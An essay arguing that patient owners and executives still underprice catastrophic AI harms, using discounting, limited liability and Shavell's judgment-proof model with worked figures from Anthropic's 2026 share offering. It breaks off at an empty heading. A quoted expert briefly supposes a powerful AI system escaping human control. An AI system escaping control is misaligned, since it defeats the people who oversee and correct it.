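# Why longer investor and executive horizons cannot price catastrophic AI harms

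## What problem are longer horizons meant to solve?

Short-termism means giving too much weight to near-term gains and losses and too little to later ones. In business, the word usually describes managers who protect next quarter's profit by cutting spending that would have paid off years later, and the shareholders who reward them for it. An owner's or manager's horizon is how far ahead they count gains and losses, and how heavily they discount the later ones.

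People who worry about dangerous AI make the same complaint about AI companies. If these companies neglect safety because their owners want money quickly, then owners and managers with longer horizons should produce safer AI. Whether that follows depends on what kind of problem an AI catastrophe is, and most of the terms used to work that out come from corporate law and economics.

### The complaint about the next quarter

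The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, required companies on American stock exchanges to report results twice a year from 1955 and every quarter from 1970. Critics have complained since the 1970s that companies are short-sighted, according to *In praise of quarterly earnings reports*, a column by the asset manager Acadian, which thinks the worry is overdone.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Why Stock Market Short-Termism Is Not the Problem in the US* (2022) describes how short-term pressure is supposed to work. In this account, investors hold shares for shorter and shorter periods and want quick returns. Hedge funds buy stakes in companies and campaign for quick changes, while boards tie executive pay to the current share price. Executives then please investors by using company cash to buy back shares, which leaves too little for long projects. Executives admit to some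 of this. In *Unlocking Value by Targeting Long term Shareholders*, by FCLTGlobal, a group that campaigns for long-term investing, half of executives say they would delay a project that creates value if going ahead meant missing a quarterly earnings target.

Economists express impatience as a number. A discount factor is the present weight, between 0 and 1, that someone gives to a dollar gained or lost at a later date. A person who would accept $95 today in place of $100 a year from now has a yearly factor of 0.95. The factor compounds, so a loss of L dollars that arrives in t years counts today as

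δ^t × L

where δ is the yearly factor. Take a company that can spend $40 million on testing now and so avoid an accident that would certainly cost it $100 million in ten years. A manager with a factor of 0.95 treats the accident as a loss of about $60 million today and pays for the testing. A manager with a factor of 0.80 treats it as a loss of about $11 million and skips the testing, and shareholders who meant to hold on for ten years end up poorer.

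Safety work at an AI company looks like the kind of spending that a manager focused on quarterly results would cut. The company immediately spends money on salaries and computing time, and it loses weeks while a competitor releases its product. The benefit is avoiding an accident in some unknown year, and accountants cannot record that in the quarter's results.

There is some sign that safety is losing out. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, which has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The companies did worst on existential safety, which includes keeping a very capable system under human control. Short-termism could explain the poor marks, but perfectly patient companies would do just as badly if they did not expect to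 pay for catastrophic harm.

### The usual remedies

Most remedies are meant to make later outcomes matter more to whoever is deciding. Patient shareholders have a higher discount factor, so the people who can hire and fire managers give more weight to future returns. Deferred pay, which a manager earns now but receives years later and can lose in between, delays the payout until after a bad decision is likely to come to light. A clawback, a rule or contract that takes back pay already awarded, means a manager can still lose the money after receiving it.

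To encourage patient shareholding, Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain allow companies to give extra votes to long-term shareholders. Some proposals would tax quick trades or lower the tax on gains from long holdings. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework* (Adams, Lesmes and Medvinsky, 2026) traces this proposal partly to concern about short-termism.

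A bolder approach is to shield managers from shareholders. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in charge indefinitely through a special class of share. Outside investors who want quick returns would then have little power to demand them. But managers who need not fear shareholders may grow lazy or expand the firm for their own benefit, and may care most about how the firm does during their own tenure.

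### How short-sighted are stock markets?

The case for all these remedies is stronger if stock markets are short-sighted, but researchers disagree about whether they are. Mark Roe of Harvard Law School, who has reviewed the studies at length, reported in a keynote in Antwerp that about half of them find short-termism where one would expect it and about half do not. Studies of quarterly reporting are more likely to find it. Several studies of activist shareholders contradict the claim that activists destroy long-term value at the companies they target.

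In Duke Fuqua's *More Frequent Reports Hurt Firms, Shareholders*, the researcher Vashishtha says that annual capital investment fell by about 1.5 percent at firms that had to start reporting more often. INFORMS's *Are Quarterly Earnings Pressures Hurting Companies’ Long-Term Innovation Prospects?* (2026) describes a study of thousands of listed US companies between 1997 and 2015 by Yuan Shi, Rachelle Sampson, Brent Goldfarb and Rafael Corredoira. They measured how often later patents built on a company's patents, and how far the company's own patents combined technological ideas in new ways. Companies under stronger short-term pressure produced fewer breakthrough and novel inventions. To test whether the pressure was the cause, the team also followed changes in which institutions owned the shares and compared firms before and after mergers and moves between public and private ownership, and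 found the same result.

Evidence from the United Kingdom points the other way. The country stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, and the consultancy Stout cites a 2017 study by Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shiva Rajgopal that found no statistically significant rise in corporate investment afterwards. But fewer than 10 percent of companies stopped issuing the reports, so the change shows that lifting the requirement does little but leaves open what would happen if companies did stop.

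Roe also looks at the whole American economy and does not find the predicted damage. Companies spent heavily on buying back shares, but they also borrowed cheaply and their cash holdings grew. Spending on research and development rose, and he attributes a fall in spending on buildings and equipment to technological change.

Roe (2022), in *Stock Market Short-Termism*, adds that the strongest studies generally find a small effect, and that nearly all of them measure it in a particular group of firms. If one company cuts its research, a rival under less pressure has more reason to invest, and the country may lose very little. The patent study counts against this argument, because private and venture-backed firms did not fully make up for the decline among listed ones. It covers only one kind of output in one period, but it bears directly on whether other firms make up the loss, which Roe says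 most studies leave untested.

Investors tend to blame short-termism more on executive pay than on quarterly reporting. In a 2026 survey, described in a comment letter to the SEC posted on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 85 percent of respondents called management incentives and pay significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting frequency. CFA Institute's *Corporate Myopia* (2025) takes the same view. The survey deserves some caution because investors read quarterly reports and would lose information if companies stopped publishing them.

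Short horizons probably cause a modest drop in long-term investment at listed companies, and changing executives' pay would probably help more than changing the reporting calendar. An AI company controlled by its founders may face less short-term pressure than the ordinary listed firms in these studies. But the studies all measure the effects of short horizons on investment and invention, and an AI disaster would do most of its damage outside those areas.

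### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that the actor does not pay. For example, someone who drives to work gets all the convenience of the trip but breathes almost none of the exhaust, which spreads over everyone.

Two features of the law can leave costs with other people even when a court would order the responsible party to pay. One is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Someone who invests $1,000 in a bakery chain loses at most $1,000, even if the chain poisons its customers and owes them millions.

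The other is that courts cannot collect money a defendant does not have. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof when the harm it may cause exceeds its reachable wealth, which is the most that courts, creditors or a clawback could take from it. An uninsured driver with $5,000 who causes a $200,000 crash is judgment-proof. The injured person may win the full $200,000 in court but will collect at most $5,000.

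Governments use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million in the United States, to value small reductions in the risk of death in money. The figure does not put a price on any particular person. Suppose 100,000 car buyers each pay $100 for a feature that cuts the buyer's risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million, and the feature prevents one death on average. By that measure, an accident that kills ten people causes $100 million of harm, not counting injuries or property damage.

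Catastrophe and extinction need separate definitions because only a catastrophe leaves people who can hold whoever caused it to account. A catastrophe here is a harm too large for whoever caused it to repay, but one that leaves survivors. On a small scale, a tenant who leaves a stove on and burns down an apartment block can never make good the loss, but his neighbors can sue him and his landlord can evict him. After extinction, there would be no one to bring a claim and no court to hear it. This differs even from a skipper sinking his boat and drowning with everyone aboard, because the passengers' families can still bring a claim against his estate.

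### Two problems with one name

Public debate often treats harm to the firm and harm to outsiders as one problem. *Missing the Target* (Gosling, 2022) summarizes the complaint that pressure for quarterly results makes companies underfund research and also neglect climate change, human rights and inequality. *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (Roe, 2022) separates the two kinds of harm, sorting six familiar charges against large corporations into two groups.

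| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| The charges | Investing too little; cutting research and development; draining cash through share buybacks | Damaging the environment; mistreating employees and others who depend on the firm; taking financial risks like those behind the 2008 crisis |
| Who loses in the long run | The firm and its shareholders | Mostly people outside the firm |
| What Roe thinks drives it | Possibly a horizon that is too short | The firm's ability to keep the profit and pass on the cost |

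Roe accepts that short horizons may cause Type A problems, subject to the mixed evidence above. He would drop the word "short-term" from Type B and call these "Type B Social Problems," because a firm can pollute profitably for decades.

His test for telling them apart compares the firm's early profit with its own later costs, properly discounted to the present. If the costs are larger, the firm has hurt itself by not looking far enough ahead, and a longer horizon would help. If the firm and its shareholders come out ahead in both the short and the long run, society may have a serious problem, but the firm's horizon did not cause it. The company that skipped $40 million of testing made a Type A mistake, because it would have to pay for the $100 million accident itself.

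Many real cases fall partly on each side. An accident can drive away a company's customers and also injure strangers the company never compensates, so the test has to be applied to each part of the loss separately.

AI companies do tell investors about the largest losses. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its share-offering filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That imbalance is to be expected, because a prospectus exists to warn people who buy shares, but it raises the question of whether an AI catastrophe is a Type A or a Type B problem. The case for patient owners depends on the answer. A Type A problem is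 a loss to the company that its owners would prevent if they looked further ahead. A Type B problem is a loss to other people that the owners could foresee years in advance and still have no financial reason to take into account.

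## Why does patience leave harm to outsiders unpriced?

Roe illustrates Type B problems with a thought experiment in *Does stock market short-termism make capitalism irresponsible?*, an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute. He imagines a corporation that puts a high value on profits it expects decades from now. He concludes that it would generally pollute as much as a short-sighted company, because neither pays for the damage.

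Roe compares a company to a commuter whose exhaust mostly harms other people. The commuter may save diligently for retirement and still have no selfish reason to leave the car at home. Roe sees the same pattern in big oil companies, which forecast energy demand decades ahead but bear only a fraction of the harm from the fuel they sell.

Roe also warns that lawmakers who blame impatient shareholders for climate damage will tax share trading or shield executives from activist investors, which upsets few voters. A carbon tax would charge polluters for the carbon they release, but it raises gasoline prices and loses votes. Roe thinks horizon reforms could even leave the climate worse off by drawing attention away from such a tax. Gosling agrees that reformers spend too much effort on buybacks and activist investors and too little on making companies bear the costs they now pass on.

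Roe suggests that this kind of thinking motivated recent European Union proposals on corporate governance, but he does not measure how much effort they diverted from other reforms, and a legislature could pass both kinds. For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to reward long-term shareholders without settling who pays after a disaster.

### The argument in steps

Roe's reasoning, combined with the limit on what a company can pay, gives an argument that applies to any dangerous business:

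1. Owners and managers who care only about money will spend a dollar on safety if it saves them more than a dollar of their own expected losses.
2. A harm to outsiders costs them something only if somebody makes them pay for it.
3. They cannot pay more than they have, so any harm beyond their reachable wealth costs them nothing extra.
4. They discount whatever they do expect to pay, and they discount it more the later it comes.
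5. Patience reduces that discount. It does not make a court more likely to hold them responsible, and it does not give them more money to pay with.
6. Patient owners will therefore still spend too little on preventing harms that they will probably not have to pay for, or could not pay for in full.

The argument assumes that owners care only about money. Roe accepts that executives' consciences can also hold a company back. For owners who do think this way, the priced share, the fraction of a possible harm that enters the decision-maker's own calculation, is

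priced share = s × d × min(1, W/H)

Here s is the chance that somebody makes the firm pay, and d, the only variable that patience affects, is the discount factor over the whole delay between the decision and the payment. W is the firm's reachable wealth and H is the size of the harm. The last term, the smaller of 1 and W/H, is the share of the harm the firm could pay for, which falls below 1 when H exceeds W.

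### A worked example

Anthropic's valuation can serve as W. It was $1.5 trillion at the November 2026 offer price, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026). This figure overstates the reachable wealth, because the shares would lose much of their value after a disaster.

Two values for H come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than $100 billion in financial loss or more than a million deaths. At $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Anthropic could in principle pay for the $100 billion loss, so only the $10 trillion harm is a catastrophe in the sense used here.

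Suppose the company is certain to have to pay (s = 1) and the harm comes ten years after the decision that causes it. An owner who discounts at 15 percent a year has d = 1/1.15^10, or about 0.25. An owner who discounts at 3 percent has d = 1/1.03^10, or about 0.74. For the $100 billion harm, W/H is 15, so the last term is 1 and the priced share is d. For the $10 trillion harm, W/H is 0.15, so the priced share is 15 percent of d.

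| Harm | Delay | Owner discounting at 15% | Owner discounting at 3% | Owner who does not discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2 years | 76% | 94% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 10 years | 25% | 74% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 2 years | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| $10 trillion | 10 years | 3.7% | 11% | 15% |

If the public also discounts at 3 percent, the patient owner gives the $100 billion harm the same weight as the public does, as supporters of patience hope.

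Patience triples the share of the $10 trillion harm that the owner prices, but that share can never pass 15 percent. Suppose a precaution would remove a 1 percent chance of this harm in ten years. The impatient owner would pay up to $3.7 billion for it, and the patient owner up to about $11 billion. The public, discounting at 3 percent, should be willing to pay up to $74 billion.

Patience also matters less when the harm comes sooner. With a two-year delay, patience raises the priced share of the $10 trillion harm only from 11 to 14 percent. The experts in the study thought that if companies and governments carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. Anyone who shares that view should expect little benefit from more patient owners.

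Owners also have no financial reason to make a very large disaster smaller. A safeguard that halved the $10 trillion harm would spare the public $5 trillion, but the owner would lose $1.5 trillion either way.

Someone who doesn't discount the future at all is still only in the last column. Roe quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hike and thinks it doesn't matter whether a child cuts herself on it next week or a century from now. A hiker who cared only about his own feet could agree and still leave the glass on the path. Similarly, Roe calls the neglect of future generations an externality because people who are not yet born take no part in today's markets, so nobody has to pay for harming them.

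### When liability fades

The example assumes that the company is certain to pay, but Roe explains why payment becomes less likely as the years pass. The company may close, go bankrupt or merge, leaving nobody to sue. It may become harder to prove what caused the harm. If a worker falls ill decades after breathing in asbestos, the company's lawyers can blame the worker's smoking. The statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, may also run out.

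An owner with a low discount rate can look impatient if the liability may lapse. Suppose the owner discounts at 3 percent and the liability has a 5 percent chance of disappearing each year. After ten years, the probability that the liability survives, s, is about 0.60, and multiplying it by the discount factor, d, gives about 0.45. An owner who was certain to pay would have to discount at about 8.4 percent to give the harm as little weight. An observer might therefore blame the owner's impatience when the law has let much of the liability lapse.

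A patient owner would also not buy insurance to cover harm beyond what the company can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, explains that a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against liabilities it will not have to pay.

### Investors who already wait for their money

Investors in AI companies already pay for profits that are a long way off. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the company's $1.5 trillion valuation at its offer price equals about 22 years of revenue at that pace. The shares ended their first day of trading at a total value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Some buyers may have planned to sell within days, and others feared an AI bubble, so not every buyer was necessarily patient. But the price makes sense only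 if somebody expects much larger profits later.

Longer horizons would probably change little at Anthropic, because a special share already shields its founders from impatient investors. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

Even where patience changes an AI developer's calculations, it may not make the developer more careful. In Roe's examples, a polluter profits now and pays much later, if at all, so patience gives the cost more weight against the profit. An AI developer's largest profits may be as distant as the harm, so patience may give more weight to both.

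Suppose that releasing a model early adds $50 billion to expected profit in ten years and creates a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster in the same year. The public's expected loss is $100 billion, but the owner would lose only $1.5 trillion in the disaster, for an expected loss of $15 billion. An owner with a 15 percent discount rate values the profit at about $12 billion today and the loss at about $4 billion. An owner with a 3 percent rate values them at about $37 billion and $11 billion. Both owners release the model, and the patient one expects to gain more from doing so.

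Chakravorti, who faulted Anthropic's filing for neglecting risks to outsiders, has worked with Oxfam on a register of 103 AI risks that tracks who bore the costs. He suggests shareholders could one day bear some of those costs, which would raise s.

### Who makes the argument about AI?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies this reasoning to AI, separating harm to a company's customers from harm to everyone else. Customers can stop buying, complain publicly or sue, so the company bears some of the cost of harming them. Harm to other people may never cost the company anything, so the paper predicts that companies will spend too little on preventing it.

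Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in the *International AI Safety Report*, which they wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace. In the formula, harm that is hard to trace lowers s, and delay lowers d. Their example is an AI system that helps someone make sexual images of a person without consent, leaving the victim to bear the psychological and social harm. They add that liability is unclear when developers, app builders and users all play a part. They conclude only that companies may lack sufficient incentives, and they do not estimate the shortfall.

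An anonymous expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues writes that AI developers could earn trillions of dollars from a system powerful enough to automate the whole economy. Such a system might also escape control or wipe out humanity, the expert adds, and then nobody would hold the developers liable. The expert blames "privatized profits but socialized harms" for pushing developers to rush and to spend too little on safety. This is one person's comment, but the panel as a whole judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them. The researchers conclude that this mismatch misaligns incentives.

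The same expert adds that several companies are developing this technology, so each company's staff are in danger from the others' recklessness. That might seem to give them all a reason to slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model of why it may not. Two developers race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. The prize is worth V, and the developer that goes second gets a share S of it. Going first costs I. The chance that the system is safe is π, and if it is unsafe each developer suffers damage D. Each developer then compares two payoffs:

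going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The damage D is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out. A developer does better by going first whenever V is greater than I / (π(1 − 2S)), however large the damage would be. A patient developer gives D more weight in both payoffs, so it still cancels. This result assumes that the rival will deploy an equally risky system anyway. If one developer's restraint made the other more careful, D would matter again.

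*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes something close to the priced share, the "priced liability wedge", which is the degree to which unchecked AI risk affects a company's profits. As the wedge approaches zero, companies cut their spending on checking AI systems to the minimum. The paper lists insurance requirements, legal enforcement, compulsory disclosure and damage to reputation as ways to raise it, but not longer horizons. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies do not count the costs of catastrophic risk when they decide whether to release a model or build a larger one.

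Anthropic accepts much of this. The company writes in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* that AI may create "unprecedentedly large externalities" and that the usual rules of corporate governance serve the public less well as externalities grow.

### Managers who leave before the harm

Roe accepts that time horizons still matter, because harm often comes to light after the people responsible have left. An executive who expects to be gone before anyone discovers the company's pollution has a selfish reason to allow it, since the executive collects a bonus on this year's higher profit and the company pays years later. Roe also accepts that pressure to meet a quarterly target can start a bad habit, as when executives put off dealing with an environmental problem for one quarter and then keep putting it off.

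He replies that the fault lies in how companies pay executives, not in the stock market. Any bonus for current profit, even one paid in cash, tempts an executive to push costs into the future. Shares that the executive must keep for many years are better because they lose value when the pollution comes to light. Shareholders have reason to insist on such pay, since they would otherwise bear the loss. But the shares will fall only if somebody makes the company pay for the harm.

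Share prices can also reflect later losses today without any change in pay. Kent Greenfield notes in the *Wake Forest Law Review* that in a well-functioning market, investors pay less for a company's shares today if its decisions will cost it money later. Future shareholders can therefore influence today's managers through the share price, but outsiders harmed by future externalities cannot.

Roe uses an example with 1,000 firms to show why profitable misconduct can look short-sighted. Each firm gains $1 million at the expense of outsiders. The authorities catch one, which loses $50 million in fines or damage to its reputation. That firm seems to have sacrificed its future for a quick profit. But together the firms gain $1 billion and lose $50 million, and each faced an expected loss of only $50,000 when it decided to go ahead.

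Roe does not discount the penalty, so even a perfectly patient manager who never left the firm would make the same choice. With a $50 million penalty, the misconduct would become unprofitable only if the authorities caught more than one firm in 50, which is 20 times as many as in his example.

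## How much of a catastrophe could an AI company pay for?

Most of the 1,000 firms in Roe's example profit from misconduct because nobody catches them. Even a firm that is caught can avoid part of the cost, because a court cannot collect money the firm does not have. Economists have worked out how this limit changes what a firm spends on safety, and Anthropic's share offering provides real figures for the calculation.

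### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person would plan for the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of harm. Large companies can be in the same position. Shavell lists oil spills, explosions, spoiled food and drugs with bad side effects among the accidents that could cost more than a firm is worth.

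In his model an injurer, meaning anyone who might cause an accident, chooses how much care to take. Care costs x. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as the injurer takes more care, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm H. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimizes

x + p(x) × H

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar.

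Suppose the law imposes strict liability, which makes injurers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. An injurer whose wealth W is at least H bears the whole cost and chooses the best level of care. An injurer with less wealth minimizes

x + p(x) × W

Because this injurer's wealth W is smaller than the harm H, a dollar spent on care saves the injurer less than it saves society as a whole, so the injurer spends too little on it. Shavell shows that injurers with very little wealth take no care, and that care then rises with wealth.

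Judgment-proof injurers also take on too many dangerous activities. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility might build the plant only because it cannot lose more than its $100 million, and then spend too little on running it safely. Real companies seem to behave this way, since studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the effect, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

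### How much care would a company buy?

Suppose an AI company that spends x on care has an accident with probability

p(x) = 1% × e^(−x/$1 billion)

With no care, the chance is 1 percent. The first $1 billion brings it down to 0.37 percent and the second to 0.14 percent. If L is the loss that the decision-maker counts, the total cost is x + p(x) × L, and the spending that makes this total smallest is

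best x = $1 billion × ln(L/$100 billion)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The $100 billion is the loss at which the first dollar of care saves exactly one dollar. Nobody who counts a smaller loss would buy any care.

In the earlier example of a $10 trillion harm, someone who counted all of it would spend $1 billion × ln(100), or about $4.6 billion, on care and leave a 0.01 percent chance of an accident. Owners who could lose only $1.5 trillion would spend $1 billion × ln(15), or about $2.7 billion, and leave a chance of about 0.067 percent, which is 6.7 times as high. They would save $1.9 billion on care and add about $5.7 billion to the expected harm.

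The same company would also build systems that should not be built. Suppose a new system would earn it $5 billion and bring no other benefit. The company would spend $2.7 billion on care and expect to lose another $1 billion in accidents, for an expected profit of $1.3 billion. But even the most careful version of the project would cost $4.6 billion in care and $1 billion in expected harm, a total of $5.6 billion, which is more than the system is worth.

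Patience would make owners more careful, but not careful enough, because they have too little to lose. Suppose the accident would come ten years after the decision. Owners who discount at 15 percent a year would spend $1.3 billion on care, and owners who discount at 3 percent would spend $2.4 billion. The extra spending would cut the chance of an accident by two thirds, from 0.27 to 0.09 percent. But a public that also discounted at 3 percent would want $4.3 billion spent, which would lower the chance to about 0.013 percent. The patient owners would leave the risk 6.7 times as high as the public would want.

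The figures for p(x) are invented, and the size of the shortfall depends on how safety spending reduces risk. If a $5 billion measure removed the 1 percent chance, the company would buy it, because its owners' expected loss is $15 billion. They would refuse a measure that cost $20 billion, although the total expected harm is $100 billion. Judgment-proof owners can therefore be quite careful when safety is cheap, but they may refuse worthwhile measures that are expensive, such as holding back a profitable model for a year.

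### Why a negligence rule needs less wealth

Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if they took less than due care, the level the court expects of them. Shavell assumes courts set due care at the best level, which is $4.6 billion in the example.

A company worth $1.5 trillion could then spend $4.6 billion on due care and owe nothing after an accident, or spend $2.7 billion and expect to lose another $1 billion, for a total of $3.7 billion. The second option is cheaper, so the company would be negligent. Richer companies have more to lose, and the two options cost the same for a company worth about $3.7 trillion. Any company worth more than that would take due care. Under strict liability, only a company worth the full $10 trillion would spend $4.6 billion.

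The negligence rule works for companies with less wealth because a company that reaches the due level of care escapes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes a payment less likely. The last few dollars of care are therefore worth far more to the company under negligence.

Owners' patience can matter more under this rule too. If the accident comes ten years later and the public discounts at 3 percent, due care is $4.3 billion. A company worth $4 trillion would meet that standard if its owners discounted at 3 percent but ignore it if they discounted at 15 percent. A company worth $1.5 trillion would ignore it at either rate.

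Under this rule, though, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, so it has no reason to count them when it decides whether to go ahead. The company with the $5 billion system would build it, because it would spend only $4.6 billion on care. Shavell points out that this happens no matter how rich the company is.

Courts would also have to know what due care requires, which is hard when experts disagree about how to make a powerful AI system safe. An AI company's own warnings might help a court decide what the company should have foreseen. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation."

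### Exceptions to the rule

Shavell treats care as effort, like paying attention while driving, which doesn't use up the injurer's money. But companies mostly buy care with cash. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain a point that T. Randolph Beard made in 1990 about why this matters. If an accident would bankrupt a company, the company would lose any money it hadn't already spent on care. So if the chance of the accident is 50 percent, a dollar of care effectively costs the company 50 cents, and it may spend more on care than is best for everyone.

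The discount equals the chance of the accident, so it is large only when a ruinous accident is likely. In the example, the remaining chance is below a tenth of a percent, so Beard's correction changes the company's $2.7 billion of spending by about $1 million. The correction matters more for a small, reckless firm than for a rich one facing an unlikely disaster.

Fear of ruin could also raise spending, since risk-averse owners would pay more than $15 billion to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $1.5 trillion. Shavell expects a risk-averse injurer with enough wealth to cover the harm to take more than the best level of care. But for spending to reach $4.6 billion in the example, the owners would have to treat a loss of $1.5 trillion as a risk-neutral owner would treat a loss of $10 trillion. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company might do so, but a pension fund with half a percent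 of its money in the shares probably would not.

Miceli and Segerson note that a firm may also be able to arrange its corporate structure to shield its assets from liability. It might, for instance, put a dangerous activity in a subsidiary that owns very little, so that the firm chooses W.

### What Anthropic's owners could lose

The $1.5 trillion valuation in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) is fully diluted, meaning it also counts shares that do not exist yet but that employees and others have a right to receive.

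Other counts give lower totals. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a blog post based on the amended filing of November 10, gives about 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the offering, worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The company later sold more shares than that filing planned, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. With $1.1 trillion to lose, the owners in the example would spend $2.4 billion on care instead of $2.7 billion. The $1.5 trillion figure used here is therefore more generous to Anthropic.

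Anthropic has already paid a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). That is a tenth of a percent of the company's value at the offer price. A $10 trillion harm would be more than 6,000 times the settlement. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. In practice, nobody can collect more than Anthropic has.

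Insurance would not fill the gap. The prospectus that warned of existential risk also states, in a passage Nolan quotes, that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the worst AI disasters. The figures in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* support this. Companies seem unable to buy more than about $20 billion of cover for accidents, and all American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion beyond what they have set aside for expected claims.

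Like any judgment-proof company, Anthropic would have little reason to buy full insurance, even if an insurer offered it. For a $10 trillion harm, 85 percent of the premium would cover losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

### Three sizes of harm

The two harms used so far are $100 billion and $10 trillion, the value of a million lives at $10 million each. At that value per life, a disaster that killed all 8.2 billion people alive would come to $82,000 trillion. The table shows what Anthropic's owners could lose in each case and the recommended level of care under the example's formula, ignoring any delay.

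| Harm | Most the owners could lose, as a share of the harm | Best spending on care | Owners' spending on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 trillion | 15% | $4.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $82,000 trillion | 0.002% | $13.6 billion | $2.7 billion |

For a $100 billion harm, the owners and the public have the same interests, and in this example neither would pay for care. Once the harm exceeds $1.5 trillion, the owners' spending stops rising, so they would spend the same $2.7 billion to prevent a million deaths as to prevent everyone's death. In the last row, the risk that remains after their spending is about 55,000 times the best level.

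The $82,000 trillion estimate is contested. Poorer countries generally use lower values for a statistical life, because people with less money can pay less to avoid a risk. Some economists would adjust the American figure for income before using it abroad, and critics answer that this treats a poor person's life as worth less than a rich person's. The American figure also comes from choices people make about small risks, so applying it to the certain death of everyone is a large extrapolation. But a lower value would hardly change the conclusion about owners. At $1 million per life, the harm would be $8,200 trillion, and owners could still lose only about 0.02 percent of that.

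Even 0.002 percent is too high for extinction, since it assumes that someone would survive to be compensated. But the calculation also understates what the owners stand to lose, because it counts only their money and leaves out what they would pay to save their own lives.

### Money that vanishes when victims need it

After a disaster, customers would leave and the share price would collapse. Before the accident, owners would count that loss just as they would count compensation paid to victims, so $1.5 trillion is still a fair upper limit on what might make them careful. But the victims could collect only what remained of the company's value.

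Cash would most reliably remain after a catastrophe. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion when it filed its prospectus. The company then received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). The total is nearly $250 billion before fees and any spending since. Anthropic could probably pay for a $100 billion harm out of cash if it had not already spent the money on computers.

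Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, puts its infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers could claim compensation for broken contracts, and accident victims would have to share its remaining assets with those suppliers.

Selling more shares would be difficult too. Suppose a court ordered Anthropic to pay $500 billion. At $83 a share, it could raise the money by selling about 6 billion new shares. But if the price had fallen by 80 percent, the whole company would be worth $300 billion, and no sensible investor would put in $500 billion that would go straight to the victims.

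A manufacturer that goes bankrupt usually has land and machinery to sell. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an AI start-up's most valuable assets are its algorithms, its brand and the knowledge of its staff. These are often hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Staff in California can leave for a competitor because the state does not enforce agreements that would prevent it, and there might be no buyer for the model that caused the disaster.

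The companies with the most reason to rescue Anthropic might be in trouble at the same time. The seven companies that bought its shares privately include Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, and all seven earn money from AI. An accident bad enough to bankrupt Anthropic would probably frighten investors away from the whole industry, which would hurt those companies too. AI shares can also fall steeply without any accident. By the time Anthropic sold its shares, the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index, had lost 13 percent since early October, according to Dina.

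### Could frontier developers pay $20 billion?

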